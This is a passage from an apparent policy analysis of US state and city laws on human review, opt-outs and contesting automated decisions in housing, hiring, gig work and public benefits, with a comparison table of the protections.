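Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the company must honour an opt-out at the first two levels but may refuse it at the third if it gives the tenant certain information about the decision. A careless check therefore does not free the company from its duty, though it might under a law limited to "solely" automated decisions. The third level is still fairly easy to reach. The definition reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* requires the employee to consider the data "or any output", so careful thought about the score alone might be enough. California's ADMT rules also require the employee to examine other relevant information.

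The Colorado Department of Law's *Code of Colorado Regulations* requires companies to give people advance notice that explains in plain language how the profiling works, what part any human plays and how to opt out. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Colorado's new law on human review, SB 26-189, does not address how it fits with these older rules. A tenant may therefore be able to opt out under the older rules and get a human review under the new law.

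An opt-out from profiling also gives people less than the human alternative in the Blueprint. The Minnesota and Connecticut provisions let someone stop a company from using their data for profiling, but do not require the company to have a person decide the application instead. A company in Minnesota must act on an opt-out as soon as feasible, but may take up to 45 days. Its software can refuse a tenant in seconds, so a tenant would have to opt out well before applying.

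### Questioning the result

In 2024 Minnesota became the first state to add a right to contest profiling to its general privacy act, effective 31 July 2025. The Minnesota Legislature's *Consumer Personal Data Rights* gives a person "the right to question the result of the profiling", learn the reason for it and see the data used to reach it. Where feasible, the company must also tell the person what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time. If the decision rested on inaccurate data, the person can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

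This right is broader than the state's opt-out. Perkins Coie notes that the opt-out applies only to "automated" decisions, while a person can question profiling behind any decision with a sufficiently serious effect. If a letting agent reads the tenant's score of 41 and refuses her, she can still question the score.

The right could work well for the rejected tenant, who could see the incomplete list of breaches, send the letters that cleared her and ask for a new evaluation. But the statute does not require a human to do the new evaluation, so the company could correct the record and run the same software again. The statute also does not specify who decides whether the data was inaccurate, so the company will presumably be the first to decide whether its own data was wrong.

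The *MCDPA Template Letter* from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office makes the right easier to use by providing wording for a request. Consumers can use it to ask a company to review the outcome, although the statute requires a re-evaluation only when the data was wrong.

A company has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. If it refuses to act, the tenant can appeal within the company, which then has 45 days to respond and can extend this by 60. She could wait 195 days in all, not counting the time she takes to write the appeal, and the section does not require the company to hold the flat for her. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, according to Centraleyes' *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act*, but individuals cannot sue. Since the end of January 2026, companies no longer automatically get 30 days to fix violations.

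Connecticut's 2025 amendments, in force since July 2026, created a weaker right than Minnesota's. People may question a result, learn the reason and review their data only "if feasible". Kim argues that this removes an incentive to design explainable systems, because a company whose system is inexplicable can say that an explanation is not feasible. Minnesota requires companies to give the reason without that qualification, so the same company would have to change its system or break the law there. Connecticut also left out the duty to tell people how they could get a different decision.

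The 2025 text of Connecticut's act offered re-evaluation only for housing decisions. The act does not cover the use of data in consumer reports to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates it, so a tenant refused because of a screening company's report would often have to dispute it under that law instead. The state right is most useful when a landlord relies on its own records. The act also exempts state agencies, non-profit organisations, insurers and many banks.

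Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) reports that a further amendment to the privacy act, signed on 27 May 2026, added rules for certain employment-related processing and profiling decisions. The act had previously exempted job applicants' data, which left most hiring decisions outside its scope.

### Hiring and gig work

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias and must notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The notice must let a candidate "request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but the city's implementing rules state that employers need not provide an alternative process. An employer can therefore refuse a candidate's request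 to have a recruiter read her CV.

Few employers appear to have complied even with the duties to publish. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits on 18 and notices for candidates on 13. Some of the others did not use such software, and some may have concluded that theirs did not substantially assist their recruiters. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from those that broke the law. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had examined 32 companies and found one not complying, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

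A Connecticut law signed in 2026 will also require employers to tell applicants and workers about software that materially influences decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, employers will have to disclose the tool's name, its purpose and the data it uses, starting in October 2027. The law doesn't require a bias audit, but it makes clear that employers cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to the software.

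Seattle went further for people who deliver food or do other jobs through an app. Since January 2025, the city has required companies with at least 250 such workers to have a human review deactivations, which cut workers off from the app and the income they earn through it. Workers normally get 14 days' notice, though companies can act faster in cases of serious misconduct. Workers also get the records behind the decision and can challenge it. Under these rules, the drivers in the Blueprint's example, who lost their work by automated email, would have had a warning and a person to contest the decision with.

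In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. If they relied primarily on software, a human reviewer would have had to consider other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" and to restrictions he considered too broad. He also pointed to the state privacy agency's new rules on automated decision-making technology. Those rules cover dismissal, but not where a manager is properly involved, whereas SB 7 would have regulated some decisions even with that involvement.

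### State agencies and a disputed definition

New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, was originally the closest state counterpart to the federal rules for agencies. It required "continued and operational meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated systems to decide on public benefits or in other ways that affected people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's limitations and have the power to approve, deny or modify its decisions. In February 2025 the legislature rewrote the act to focus on a public inventory of agencies' AI and disclosure of the tools they use in employment. The inventory helps journalists and auditors, but it doesn't give people whose benefits have stopped anyone to appeal to.

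Virginia's HB 2094 would have let people appeal adverse decisions by high-risk AI, with human review where technically feasible. But the bill's definition of the AI's role depended partly on whether a human had reviewed or meaningfully considered the output. Critics saw a loophole, because a company could add a person to the process and argue that the law no longer applied. People could then have lost the right to appeal because a hurried employee had taken part in the decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025, mainly because he thought it would burden businesses and discourage innovation.

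### The protections compared

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Reviewer's powers | Main exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care as not medically necessary | Before the decision | Clinician makes the decision | Medicare Advantage and self-insured employers | State regulators; wilful violations by health plans are crimes |
| Colorado Privacy Act opt-out | Profiling behind a significant decision | On request | No reviewer required | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | Attorney general and district attorneys |
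| Minnesota right to question | Profiling behind any decision with serious effects | After the decision | No human reviewer required | Re-evaluation only if data was inaccurate | Attorney general |
| Connecticut right to question (2025 text) | Profiling behind an automated decision with serious effects | After the decision | No human reviewer required | "If feasible"; re-evaluation for housing only | Attorney general |
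| New York City Local Law 144 | Software that substantially assists or replaces judgement in hiring or promotion | Notice ten business days before use | No reviewer required | Employer may refuse an alternative | City consumer and worker agency |
| Seattle deactivation law | Cutting a gig worker off from an app | Normally 14 days' notice, then a challenge | A human must review the deactivation | Companies with fewer than 250 workers | City labour office |

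### Where the wording came from

None of these provisions cites the Blueprint, and some are older. New York City passed Local Law 144 and Colorado passed its privacy act in 2021, a year before the White House released the Blueprint. The health insurance laws resemble the Blueprint's call for human consideration in sensitive fields, but RISE Health traces them to the federal rules for Medicare Advantage.

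The privacy acts have a separate origin. *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025) quotes a speaker who helped write Minnesota's act as saying that eighteen of the state acts follow a framework from Washington State, and that other states had started to copy Minnesota's additions. Kim found that Connecticut's "if feasible" mirrors the wording on human review in Colorado's 2024 law. Colorado has since dropped the phrase, but it remains in Connecticut's 2025 amendments.
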